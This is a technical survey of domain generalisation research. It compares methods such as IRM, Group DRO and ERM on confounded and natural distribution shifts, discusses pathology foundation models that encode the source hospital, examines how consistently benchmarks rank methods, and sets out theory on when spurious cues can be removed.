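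On the same pneumonia task and the same X-rays, CORAL beat ERM by 3.8 points with the natural shift alone and by 1.3 points with the gender cue also planted. None of the methods consistently overcame the planted cue, even though it was simple. So planting a cue does not by itself favour these methods. Zhang and colleagues found significant gains only when the cue was extreme, and they suspect that real cues are subtler and harder to isolate.

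Giving the model the patient's gender as an input lowered ERM's AUC on eICU from 0.766 to 0.652. It also widened the gap between men and women in the share of deaths correctly predicted, from 25 to 53 percentage points. None of the alternatives to ERM improved both accuracy and fairness.

Zhang and colleagues also reran Colored MNIST. As in DomainBed, no method did significantly better than ERM when they chose settings on the training domains. When they chose settings on the test domain, some methods beat ERM even if both training domains had the same distribution. Comparing identical domains cannot reveal which cue is unstable, so the gain must come from something else. The team attributes it to early stopping on test-domain data and to random differences between batches.

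The researchers advise hospitals with enough labelled data to consider training their own models. Locally trained models beat transferred ones in almost every case, although the Alicante hospital had about 100,000 X-rays to train on and many hospitals have far fewer.

### Larger comparisons in pathology

*Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) tested 28 algorithms on MIDOG22, a dataset for finding dividing cells in tumour tissue, holding out each domain in turn. ERM with stain augmentation did best. Two general-purpose methods, RSC and EQRM, were close behind with F1 scores of 75.7% and 75.2%, and IGA had the lowest accuracy and F1 score. The survey concludes that careful experiment design and stain augmentation can be very effective, but that no single method suits every case.

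This agrees with the Camelyon17 results, where altering the stain also worked better than general-purpose methods. Pathology images are also a third kind of medical data, after X-rays and eICU records, on which IGA did no better than ERM when the data had no planted cue. Such rankings require many training runs. The survey needed 1,260 for one dataset, and *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology* (Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues, 2024) used 7,560 to compare 30 algorithms on three tasks.

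### Do foundation models still encode the hospital?

Many pathology teams now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on huge numbers of unlabelled slides. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models and found that all of them strongly encoded which hospital a slide came from, although training on many hospitals might be expected to teach a network to ignore the differences between them.

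They took 2,000 tissue patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres, choosing centres that each supplied several of the cancer types. A foundation model turns each patch into a list of numbers, and patches with similar numbers are neighbours. The team's robustness index compares how many of a patch's 50 nearest neighbours share its cancer type with how many share its centre:

$$\text{robustness index} = \frac{\sum_i a_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

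Here $a_i$ is the number of patch $i$'s 50 neighbours with the same cancer type, $b_i$ is the number from the same centre, and both sums cover all the patches. An index above 1 means that cancer type shapes the neighbourhood more than centre does. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. The other models whose scores de Jong and colleagues discuss ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored lower (0.74) than its predecessor Phikon (0.84). The ten patches from one slide share both cancer type and centre, which pulls the index towards 1, so the true difference between the two influences may be larger.

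A simple classifier on top of Phikon-v2 identified the correct centre for 99.3% of patches and the correct cancer type for 83%. A model can encode the hospital without a classifier using it, so de Jong and colleagues also classified each patch by its nearest neighbours and checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from when the answer was wrong. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the patch's own centre, compared with the fifth expected if the centre made no difference.

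Later work has mostly confirmed this. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a study by Kömen and colleagues of 20 foundation models, none of which was fully robust. Models pretrained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.69), but correcting both the stain and the models' features did not remove the performance drops between centres. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) still describes leading models as encoding the source institution more strongly than disease status, and notes that many studies test on a single institution, which cannot reveal this problem. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 models by robustness on three benchmarks and found nearly the same order on each (rank correlation about 0.90). Robustness to site differences therefore seems to be a fairly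 stable property of a pathology model, at least across benchmarks built from real site differences.

A high score on Camelyon17 does not rule out this kind of confounding. Tumour is equally common at all five of its hospitals, so a network can encode the hospital in great detail and still reach 97%. If a team then trains the same network on pooled data from hospitals with different disease rates, the hospital helps predict disease, as it did in the X-ray studies.

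Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, found that foundation models also give different outputs for the same tissue on different scanners. They reduced the effect with an extra loss term during fine-tuning. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) adjusts pretrained models using matched images of the same tissue. This resembles the targeted augmentations that worked on WILDS, since both train the network to ignore specific differences. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review, describes H0-mini, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, which was more robust to stain and scanner changes than larger models.

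The evidence for radiology is thinner. That review draws its examples of site robustness from pathology, and the X-ray networks that Zech, Compton and Zhang studied were DenseNets pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Their results show that X-rays contain strong signals of which hospital they came from, but not how much a radiology foundation model would rely on those signals.

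## Do different benchmarks rank the same methods in the same order?

Pathology foundation models ranked in nearly the same order on three benchmarks built from real differences between sites. Rankings of methods for handling spurious correlations are much less stable, even across benchmarks that researchers use for the same purpose.

### Disagreement between popular benchmarks

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares 20 methods on SubpopBench, a collection of 12 datasets with subpopulation shift, using more than 10,000 trained models. The methods improved accuracy on the worst group under some kinds of shift but not others.

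Bell and colleagues calculated how strongly the published worst-group accuracies of 22 methods, by their count, correlate between each pair of datasets. Scores on Waterbirds and on CelebA, the celebrity faces dataset, correlate only mildly. Scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ correlate negatively, so methods that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. For example, DFR, which trains a network in the ordinary way and then refits only its last layer on data balanced across groups, is the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

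Worst-group accuracy averages 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, but it varies about as much between methods on both, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points. The disagreement in rankings is therefore not due to one benchmark being too easy to separate the methods.

A more likely cause is that the two datasets contain different problems. NICO++ has photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. Yang and colleagues list spurious correlation among the shifts in Waterbirds but not among those in NICO++. In Waterbirds, 73% of the training images belong to one group and only 56 images belong to the smallest, which rebalancing can give more weight. In NICO++, the largest group holds 1.3% of the images, and some groups have no training images, so rebalancing cannot help them.

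### Three tests and the statistic K

Bell and colleagues propose three tests that a benchmark for spurious correlations should pass. The first, ERM failure, requires ERM's accuracy to differ between groups, since otherwise a method has nothing to fix. The second, discriminative power, requires worst-group accuracy to differ between methods. They measure both differences with standard deviations. The third, convergent validity, requires a benchmark to agree more with benchmarks that pose a similar problem than with those that pose a different one.

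To apply the last test, they needed a measure of how similar two benchmarks are. Their statistic $K$ compares two versions of the same network. One is trained with ERM. The other uses a reweighted loss, in which each example counts in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so that relying on the cue costs more. $K$ is the log ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

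$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

A high $K$ means that reweighting greatly helps the worst group. The values are small, so they are probably averages per test example. If so, Waterbirds' $K$ of 1.32 means that the reweighted model assigns the right answer about 3.7 times the probability that ERM does. NICO++ has a $K$ of −0.47, so reweighting does harm there.

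| Benchmark | K | Spread of ERM accuracy across groups | Spread of methods' scores | Convergent validity | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 | DFR |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 | CBLoss |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 | LISA |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 | ReWeight |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 | Group DRO |
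| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 | LISA |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 | Group DRO |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 | ReSample |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 | CRT |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 | Group DRO |

Eight different methods come first at least once across these ten benchmarks and NICO++. Focal, a loss that gives more weight to examples the model predicts poorly, wins on NICO++. The winner can also change on a single benchmark. DFR is best on Waterbirds in the published scores, but LISA, a method that mixes pairs of training examples, is best in this table, which follows the same training procedure.

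ImageNetBG fails all three tests. ERM performs about equally well on all its groups, and the methods all score about the same. MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, fails only the convergent validity test. Bell and colleagues note that its creators did not intend it as a test of spurious correlations.

Convergent validity is the slope of a line showing how fast agreement between benchmarks falls as the difference in their $K$ grows. Waterbirds and Citybirds have the steepest slopes, partly because they are near copies of each other with the same $K$. Bell and colleagues made Citybirds with the Waterbirds script, changing only the backgrounds to city and countryside.

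In other checks, $K$ behaved as a measure of reliance on a cue should. It rose when the team strengthened the correlation between background and bird type, fell when they covered the backgrounds with noise, and rose when they covered the birds instead. They also built Animals vs. Plants, which has the same group sizes as Waterbirds but a cue that is very hard to see (whether the photograph comes from Asia or Europe). Its $K$ is only 0.22, so unequal group sizes alone do not produce a high value.

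However, a high $K$ does not prove that a spurious cue is involved. CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, has a slightly higher $K$ than Waterbirds, but Yang and colleagues attribute its difficulty to rare classes and rare patient groups, not to a spurious correlation. Giving rare examples more weight helps in either case, so $K$ may measure how much rebalancing helps, whatever the reason.

### Choosing a method from the most similar benchmark

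If $K$ captures what matters for choosing a method, someone with a new dataset could calculate its $K$, find the valid benchmark with the closest value and use the method that does best there. Bell and colleagues tested this approach on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the new one, and compared it with two simpler rules. The first picks the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which is Group DRO. The second averages over only the valid benchmarks and picks ReSample, which draws examples from small groups more often during training.

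| New dataset | Closest benchmark | Method chosen from it | Worst-group accuracy | Group DRO | ReSample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert | CBLoss | 87.4% | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| CheXpert | Citybirds | ReWeight | 74.0% | 71.8% | 74.2% |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | LISA | 88.5% | 89.5% | 88.2% |
| Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | LISA | 71.1% | 70.8% | 71.0% |
| MetaShift | Colored MNIST | LISA | 72.3% | 75.9% | 80.0% |
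| NICO++ | MetaShift | ReSample | 35.6% | 33.3% | 35.6% |
| Waterbirds | Citybirds | ReWeight | 86.7% | 84.8% | 85.6% |
| Dollar Street | NICO++ | Focal | 59.3% | 58.7% | 58.8% |

The closest benchmark gave the best choice in five of eight cases, counting a tie on NICO++. Most of the gains are small. On Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from different regions of the world, the chosen method was 0.6 points better than Group DRO. The only large difference is a loss on MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs in photographs taken indoors or outdoors. The chosen method was almost 8 points worse than ReSample there, and the closest valid benchmark was not very close, with a $K$ of 0.80 against 0.18.

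Averaged over the eight datasets, choosing by $K$ gives 71.8%, Group DRO 71.5% and ReSample 72.3%, so using ReSample every time would have worked slightly better than matching benchmarks. This fits another of Bell and colleagues' findings, that CRT, ReWeight, ReSample and Group DRO, which all give more influence to rare classes or groups, score consistently well across benchmarks.

CheXpert is the most relevant case for predicting natural shifts from planted ones, because it uses real X-rays and the benchmark closest to it, Citybirds, has a planted cue. On CheXpert, the method that did best on Citybirds scored about one point below the best method. So a planted benchmark can point to a good method when rebalancing helps on both datasets. The comparison leaves out ERM, so it does not show how much someone would gain by switching from it.

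### Ranking four methods on WILDS

For a similar comparison between two natural shifts, the table ranks four methods on CivilComments (toxic comments) and Camelyon17 (tumours) by the WILDS scores that Koh and colleagues published. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the methods, and it is −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

| Method | CivilComments | Rank | Camelyon17 | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
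|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 56.0% | 4 | 70.3% | 1 | 9 |
| CORAL | 65.6% | 3 | 59.5% | 4 | 1 |
| IRM | 66.3% | 2 | 64.2% | 3 | 1 |
| Group DRO | 70.0% | 1 | 68.4% | 2 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 12. With $n = 4$ methods, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 12}{4 \times 15} = -0.2$$

The three alternatives to ERM rank in the same order on both datasets: Group DRO, then IRM, then CORAL. The rankings differ only because ERM is last on one dataset and first on the other.

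Four methods are too few to conclude much. They can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24. The difference between Group DRO and ERM on Camelyon17 is also within the noise, and if the two swapped places, the correlation would be +0.4. Bell and colleagues also report disagreement between WILDS datasets, but they calculated it from the same four methods, so it has the same weakness.

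Seven other WILDS datasets have scores for all four methods, and CivilComments has a negative rank correlation with every one of them, ranging from −0.4 to −1. Those seven and Camelyon17 all have new test domains, and 27 of the 28 pairs among them have a positive correlation, mostly because ERM ranks near the top and IRM near the bottom. These natural benchmarks therefore show fairly consistently that the alternatives to ERM do not help. CivilComments, the one structured like Waterbirds, is the exception.

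### Robustness to blur and noise

Taori and colleagues compared far more models, testing 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions to see whether robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to natural ones. The artificial changes included 38 kinds of image corruption, such as blur, noise and simulated fog, as well as adversarial attacks, which alter pixels slightly to fool the classifier.

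More accurate networks usually do better on every test set, so a ranking by raw accuracy would mostly reflect general quality. To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues calculated effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the shifted images minus the accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same score on standard images. The table gives the correlation between robustness to artificial changes and effective robustness on four natural test sets.

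| Natural test set | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (the rebuilt ImageNet test set) | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames) | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust (video frames) | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Robustness to corruptions moderately predicted performance on video frames but barely predicted performance on the two sets of still photographs. Some individual corruptions, such as blur and brightness changes, were better predictors than the average of all corruptions. But networks trained on blurred or brightened images gained little on the natural sets, so the correlation does not mean that training against blur would help.

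This evidence bears only indirectly on manually confounded benchmarks. Blur removes information from a test image regardless of its label, whereas a model fails on a confounded benchmark because it learned to rely on a misleading cue planted in the training data. A network could therefore cope well with blur and still classify every bird by its background. Taori and colleagues also tested no models trained with domain generalisation methods or Group DRO. Their results show that success on one kind of artificial shift need not carry over to natural shifts, but other studies are needed to test whether the same is true of planted cues.

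### Planting a cue in WILDS data

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, came closer to such a test. They trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six datasets. Four contain simple objects, such as coloured shapes or toys, whose properties the researchers could control. The other two are Camelyon17 and iWildCam from WILDS. The researchers created three kinds of shift: a spurious correlation, a property that is rare in training, and a property that is absent from training.

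The spurious-correlation test on Camelyon17 replaced the usual split with patches selected so that, with a few exceptions, a patch's hospital determined whether it contained tumour. On iWildCam, the same test paired each animal with the location where it appears most often. The test for a property absent from training kept the WILDS split, in which the test hospitals and cameras are new. The same images were therefore used to study both a planted cue and a natural shift.

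The best method depended on the shift. Under the spurious correlation, learned augmentation did best on average over all six datasets. It trains a second network to redraw each image with a different property, such as another hospital's appearance. When some properties were absent from the training data, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet worked best on the four controlled datasets, but ordinary augmentation and DANN did better on Camelyon17. On iWildCam, the best results came from changing the architecture to a vision transformer or even a simple fully connected network.

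The ranking of augmentations also differed between benchmarks. Randomly altering the colours was essential on two of the controlled datasets but harmful on Camelyon17. This is consistent with the gains from stain augmentation, which varies only the colours of the two stains.

The ranking can disappear if researchers change which attribute the model predicts from the same images. When Wiles and colleagues trained models to name a shape and tested them on a colour absent from training, the methods scored differently. When the models instead had to name the colour of an unfamiliar shape, all 19 methods scored almost perfectly. Wiles and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot choose the best method in advance from the dataset alone.

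More training data can shrink one method's lead over another without changing their order. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares methods on a version of Colored MNIST. With 500 training images, IRM scored 72.0% and ERM 69.0%. With 2,000, they scored 91.0% and 90.0%, and that one-point lead is about as large as the variation between runs.

### A larger comparison with mixed shifts

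*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) extended this design to shifts that occur together, such as a spurious background colour combined with an object colour absent from training. The study compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets and trained more than 100,000 models. Of these pairs, 165 come from five controlled datasets, and the other three come from iWildCam, FMoW (satellite images) and Camelyon17.

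They report that a method that helps with one kind of shift tends to help with others, which seems to contradict Bell and colleagues. But they base this mainly on different shifts within the controlled datasets, where the images and the task stay the same. The order of the methods differs considerably between the controlled datasets and the WILDS ones. For the 20 methods and architectures they trained themselves, the rank correlation between average accuracy on the two sets is about 0.29 for networks trained from scratch and 0.54 for networks pretrained on ImageNet. With 20 methods, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance.

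The gains over a plain ResNet-18, the network that all the special methods use, show the problem more directly. The table lists five of these gains in percentage points.

| Method | Controlled, from scratch | WILDS, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | WILDS, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment (random image changes) | +9.0 | −2.0 | +3.8 | +6.7 |
| PnD (removes spurious cues) | +5.7 | −3.9 | −3.9 | −1.3 |
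| Group DRO | +0.8 | −5.7 | −0.3 | +2.8 |
| CausIRL-C (matches features across the training data) | +1.7 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +6.4 |
| IRM | −2.6 | −14.4 | −1.3 | −3.7 |

When networks were trained from scratch, ten of the 16 special methods beat the plain network on the controlled datasets, but only one of those ten, CausIRL-C, also beat it on the WILDS datasets, by half a point. The results matched much better with pretraining, where all six methods that beat the plain network on the controlled datasets also beat it on WILDS. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because 13 of the 16 methods beat the plain network on WILDS, and replacing the ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 gained 6.1 points, almost as much as RandAugment.

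These averages do not isolate the effect of planted cues, because only four of the seven combinations of shifts in the controlled datasets include a spurious correlation. The others involve rare or absent properties. The controlled datasets are also very small, with as few as 49 training images for some shifts and 80 test images in one dataset.

Jeon and colleagues also tested seven large pretrained models without further training. LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, had the highest accuracy of any model on the controlled datasets (88.2%) but the lowest on the WILDS datasets (24.0%). GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 45.2%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current systems may do much better. The drop is probably due more to the tasks than to the shifts, since naming a shape or telling a toy car from a toy truck takes far less specialised knowledge than finding tumour cells.

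## Why do confounded and natural shifts favour different methods?

Methods built to ignore unstable cues mostly do worse than ERM on WILDS, even where ERM's accuracy drops sharply. A method can remove an unstable cue perfectly and still do worse than ERM on a real shift, so these results don't necessarily mean the methods failed to do what they were built to do.

### When an unstable cue is worth keeping

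Suppose a classifier has two cues for a balanced yes-or-no label. The stable cue is right 75% of the time everywhere, while the unstable cue is right 90% of the time in the training data. Given the label, whether one cue is right is independent of whether the other is.

As in Colored MNIST, the unstable cue is usually right when the two cues disagree. It alone is right on 22.5% of training examples, compared with 7.5% for the stable cue. The predictor with the highest training accuracy therefore always follows the unstable cue, and scores 90%. The table shows how its accuracy changes as the unstable cue weakens.

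| Unstable cue right at test | Accuracy of the best training predictor | Drop from training | Accuracy of the stable cue alone | Gain from dropping the unstable cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 75% | −15 |
| 80% | 80% | 10 | 75% | −5 |
| 75% | 75% | 15 | 75% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 40 | 75% | +25 |
| 10% | 10% | 80 | 75% | +65 |

The last row resembles Colored MNIST, where removing the cue gains 65 points. In the second row, accuracy falls by 10 points, but a method that removed the cue completely would lose another 5. A perfectly working version of IRM can therefore score below ERM on a natural benchmark even when the shift causes a real drop in accuracy.

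The closest test of this explanation on WILDS is the animal-pasting experiment on iWildCam. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera removed habitat as a cue and gave a macro F1 1.8 points lower than pasting that preserved it. The explanation fits Camelyon17 less well. Fine-tuned CLIP models reach at least 96% accuracy at the fifth hospital, so the cues that still work there are far more than 75% accurate.

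ERM can also rely on an unstable cue when a stable cue always predicts the label correctly. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) gave handwritten digits an extra input that was correlated with the label during training and disagreed with it at test. The stronger the correlation in training, the worse a linear classifier did at test, although the digits alone were enough to separate the classes.

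Qiao and Low explain this kind of failure through the cost of memorising exceptions. Among classifiers that fit the training data perfectly, gradient descent tends to find the one with the smallest weights. For linear classifiers with more parameters than examples, they prove that the one relying on the spurious cue is likely to have the smaller weights if

$$\|w_{\text{stable}}\|^2 - \|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \ge n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

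The left side is the extra weight needed to read the stable features instead of the spurious ones. On the right, $n$ is the number of training examples, $\gamma$ is the share of them on which the spurious cue matches the true label, $\eta$ is the share of labels flipped at random, and $C$ is the average weight needed to memorise one example. With 10,000 examples and a cue that matches 95% of true labels, a classifier using the cue has 500 more exceptions to memorise than one using the stable features. If 25% of the labels are flipped, it has only 250 more, because both classifiers must memorise most of the flipped labels. Flipping labels, as in Colored MNIST, therefore makes ERM more likely to use the spurious cue.

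### Correlation shift and diversity shift

In the two-cue example, the test data contain the same cues as the training data, and only their tie to the label changes. A new hospital's slides may instead have colours that never occurred in training. In *OoD-Bench* (2021), Ye, Li and colleagues (a different team from the one that analysed Colored MNIST's training domains) measure these two changes separately. Let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions, and let $z$ be a feature that does not determine the label. The set $S$ holds the feature values that occur in only one of the two distributions, and $T$ holds those that occur in both. Then

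$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

The first is diversity shift and the second is correlation shift, and both lie between 0 and 1. For a two-colour cue with equally common colours, correlation shift is the change in how often colour agrees with the label. It is 0.8 if agreement falls from 90% to 10%, and 0.1 if it falls only to 80%.

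Real images do not come with a list of such features, so the team trained a network to tell training images from test images, given each image and its label, and estimated both shifts from the network's features. On versions of Colored MNIST with one training domain, the estimates were 0.67, 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18, which are in the same order as the 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 given by the formula for colour but somewhat lower.

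| Dataset | How the shift arose | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Planted by colouring digits | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | Planted by selecting images | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO (animals and vehicles) | Planted by selecting images | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNetV2 | New images collected by the old recipe | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| PACS | Photographs, art, cartoons and sketches combined | 0.81 | 0.00 |
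| Terra Incognita | Camera traps in different places | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | Different hospitals | 1.07 | 0.00 |

In the NICO version, the selection of photographs makes the background a cue for the class. The first training domain has 400 photographs of animals in forests and 10 on snow, with the numbers reversed for vehicles. The test set has more animals on snow and more vehicles in forests.

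Camelyon17 is the only WILDS dataset in the comparison, and its diversity shift is only roughly estimated, with a value above the theoretical maximum of 1 and an error bar of 0.80. Its correlation shift of zero is also hard to interpret, because the formula counts only feature values that occur in both distributions. If the hospitals' features barely overlap, the correlation shift will be close to zero whatever cues a model uses.

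ImageNetV2 is an exception to the pattern that natural shifts are mainly diversity shifts. Nobody deliberately added a confounding cue to it, yet its correlation shift is almost as large as that of Colored MNIST. This estimate may be unreliable, though, because ImageNetV2 has only ten images per class.

### How methods rank on the two kinds of shift

Ye, Li and colleagues compared ERM with 15 other methods on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. For seven methods, the table gives some of the accuracies and a total score. A method scores +1, 0 or −1 on each dataset, depending on whether its accuracy is above, within or below ERM's error bar. During training, RSC hides the features the network relies on most, MMD matches feature distributions across domains, and SagNet discourages reliance on image style.

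| Method | Score, diversity shift | Score, correlation shift | Camelyon17 | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0 | 0 | 94.7% | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
| RSC | +2 | −1 | 94.9% | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% |
| MMD | +2 | −1 | 94.9% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% |
| SagNet | +1 | −2 | 95.0% | 30.5% | 85.8% | 69.8% |
| V-REx | −1 | +1 | 94.1% | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% |
| Group DRO | −1 | +1 | 95.2% | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% |
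| IRM | −1 | 0 | 95.0% | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% |

No method beat ERM on both kinds of shift. Three beat it under diversity shift and two under correlation shift, but all five did worse than ERM under the other kind.

The accuracies make this pattern look weaker. V-REx and Group DRO scored +1 only because of Colored MNIST, as both were within ERM's error bar on CelebA and NICO. IRM was 30 points ahead of ERM on Colored MNIST but 1.8 points behind on CelebA and within the error bar on NICO. All three datasets have a planted cue and a sizeable correlation shift, so the type of shift cannot fully explain IRM's success on Colored MNIST. The team also used test-domain data to choose the settings for Colored MNIST, which helped IRM on that dataset in DomainBed too.

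The leads under diversity shift are also small. On Camelyon17, ten methods earned +1, but none was more than 0.8 points ahead of ERM. ERM scored 24 points higher than in the original WILDS results, which left the other methods little to improve. The increase is probably due in large part to this network starting from ImageNet weights. MMD has one of the two best scores under diversity shift, yet its average accuracy over the four datasets is 69.7%, below ERM's 70.5%.

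### Many cues, and cues nobody has named

Colored MNIST and Waterbirds each contain one deliberately planted visible cue. Natural data may contain many weaker ones, which changes how much a method gains by removing them. Suppose we replace one unstable cue that is right 90% of the time with three independent ones, each right 80% of the time, while the stable cue is still right 75% of the time. The best predictor on the training data then follows the majority of the three unstable cues and is right 89.6% of the time, almost the same as with the single cue.

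If one of the three unstable cues reverses at test and is right only 20% of the time, the predictor's accuracy falls to 70.4%. Dropping all three gives 75%, a gain of under 5 points instead of 65. Dropping only the cue that reversed gives 88%, because the other two still work. Removing every unstable cue therefore helps little, and the larger gain requires knowing which cue has failed.

This explanation fits Gao and colleagues' results on WILDS, where randomising one known difference worked better than trying to remove them all. It is the best tested of these explanations on WILDS data, since the experiments covered both iWildCam and Camelyon17, but Gao and colleagues did not count the cues in either dataset. In the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital, which suggests that such cues can be numerous.

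Qiao and Low make a related conjecture that adding training domains may push even ERM towards stable features. If each domain has its own spurious cues, learning all of them may be harder than learning the stable features. They also suspect that some natural spurious cues are harder to learn than the label itself. For instance, gender may be harder to recognise in a photograph of a face than blond hair, whereas colour is far easier to recognise than a digit. They tested neither idea on WILDS's camera or hospital data.

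### When the training domains cannot expose a cue

IRM finds unstable cues by comparing training domains, so it depends on those domains differing in the right ways. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many domains IRM needs. In their model, each example has some stable features, whose relation to the label never changes, and $d_e$ unstable ones, whose average for each label differs between domains. The classifier receives a mixture of all these features and is trained on unlimited data from each of $E$ domains.

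If the mixture is linear and $E > d_e$, the best solution to IRM's objective uses only the stable features. If $E \le d_e$, the best solution also uses unstable features, because they can combine into something that looks stable. Suppose two unstable features average 2 and 1 for tumour patches at one hospital, and 1 and 2 at another. The averages for healthy patches are the negatives of these, and the spread is the same everywhere. The sum of the two features averages 3 for tumour patches at both hospitals, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal at both. Using the sum also lowers the training error, so IRM keeps it. At a new hospital where both averages for tumour patches are negative, the sum predicts the wrong label. A third training hospital with averages of 2 and 2 would show that the sum is unstable, because it would average 4 there.

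If this theorem applied to Camelyon17, its three training hospitals would be enough to rule out only two unstable features. But a shortage of domains can't explain all of IRM's failures on WILDS. IRM also did far worse than ERM on iWildCam, which has hundreds of training domains, and on the molecule data, which has tens of thousands. The theorem assumes unlimited data from each domain, but each camera or scaffold provides only a limited amount, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* describes IRM as extremely fragile to sampling.

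The result for non-linear mixtures is worse for IRM. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that uses only stable features near the training domains and all features elsewhere. It matches the ideal classifier on almost all the training data, and its IRM penalty is tiny. On a sufficiently different test domain, it makes almost the same predictions as ERM, and if the unstable features' correlation with the label reverses there, it is wrong on nearly every example. The proof shows that such a classifier exists but not that training would find it. Arjovsky and colleagues had no guarantee for the non-linear case. Their linear theorem requires the number of domains to grow with the number of parameters in the feature extractor, although two domains were often enough in their experiments.

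*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* adds conditions on the amount of data. It considers $d$ features with jointly normal distributions, of which $k$ combinations are stable, and uses $\gamma$ for how far the unstable features shift between domains (not the $\gamma$ in Qiao and Low's formula). The number of examples needed per domain is roughly

$$n^* = C_0\,\frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2}$$

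where $C_0$ depends on the noise and on how well the domains cover the unstable directions. Well below $n^*$, no method can reliably recover the stable features, and well above it, some method can. Doubling the number of domains halves the examples needed from each, so the total stays the same. Doubling $\gamma$ cuts the total to a quarter. If the domains do not differ in their unstable features, no amount of data is enough. The domains must also differ in every unstable direction, which takes at least $d-k+1$ of them, the same number as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear theorem.

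Enough data may still not make the problem solvable in practice. The paper constructs cases in which an exhaustive search finds the stable features, but any fast algorithm that did so would also solve another problem that the proof assumes to be hard. Efficient methods can succeed if the data have one of four helpful structures:

- The stable features are few.
- A statistic that is easy to compute separates stable from unstable directions.
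- The unstable features' correlations with the label visibly change between domains.
- Stable and unstable features are uncorrelated within each domain.

The paper suggests that Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds roughly have the third structure, and that subtler shifts in many features at once may have none of the last three structures. This would explain why methods that work on planted cues fail on natural shifts, but the paper did not test this explanation on WILDS.

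Its experiments on Colored MNIST only partly support the theory. With identical training domains, worst-group accuracy was 61% for IRM and 54% for ERM. With very different domains, it was 84% for IRM and 76% for ERM. More diverse domains helped both methods, but IRM's lead hardly changed. Comparing identical domains could not have revealed the unstable cue, so something else must have produced IRM's 7-point lead in that case.

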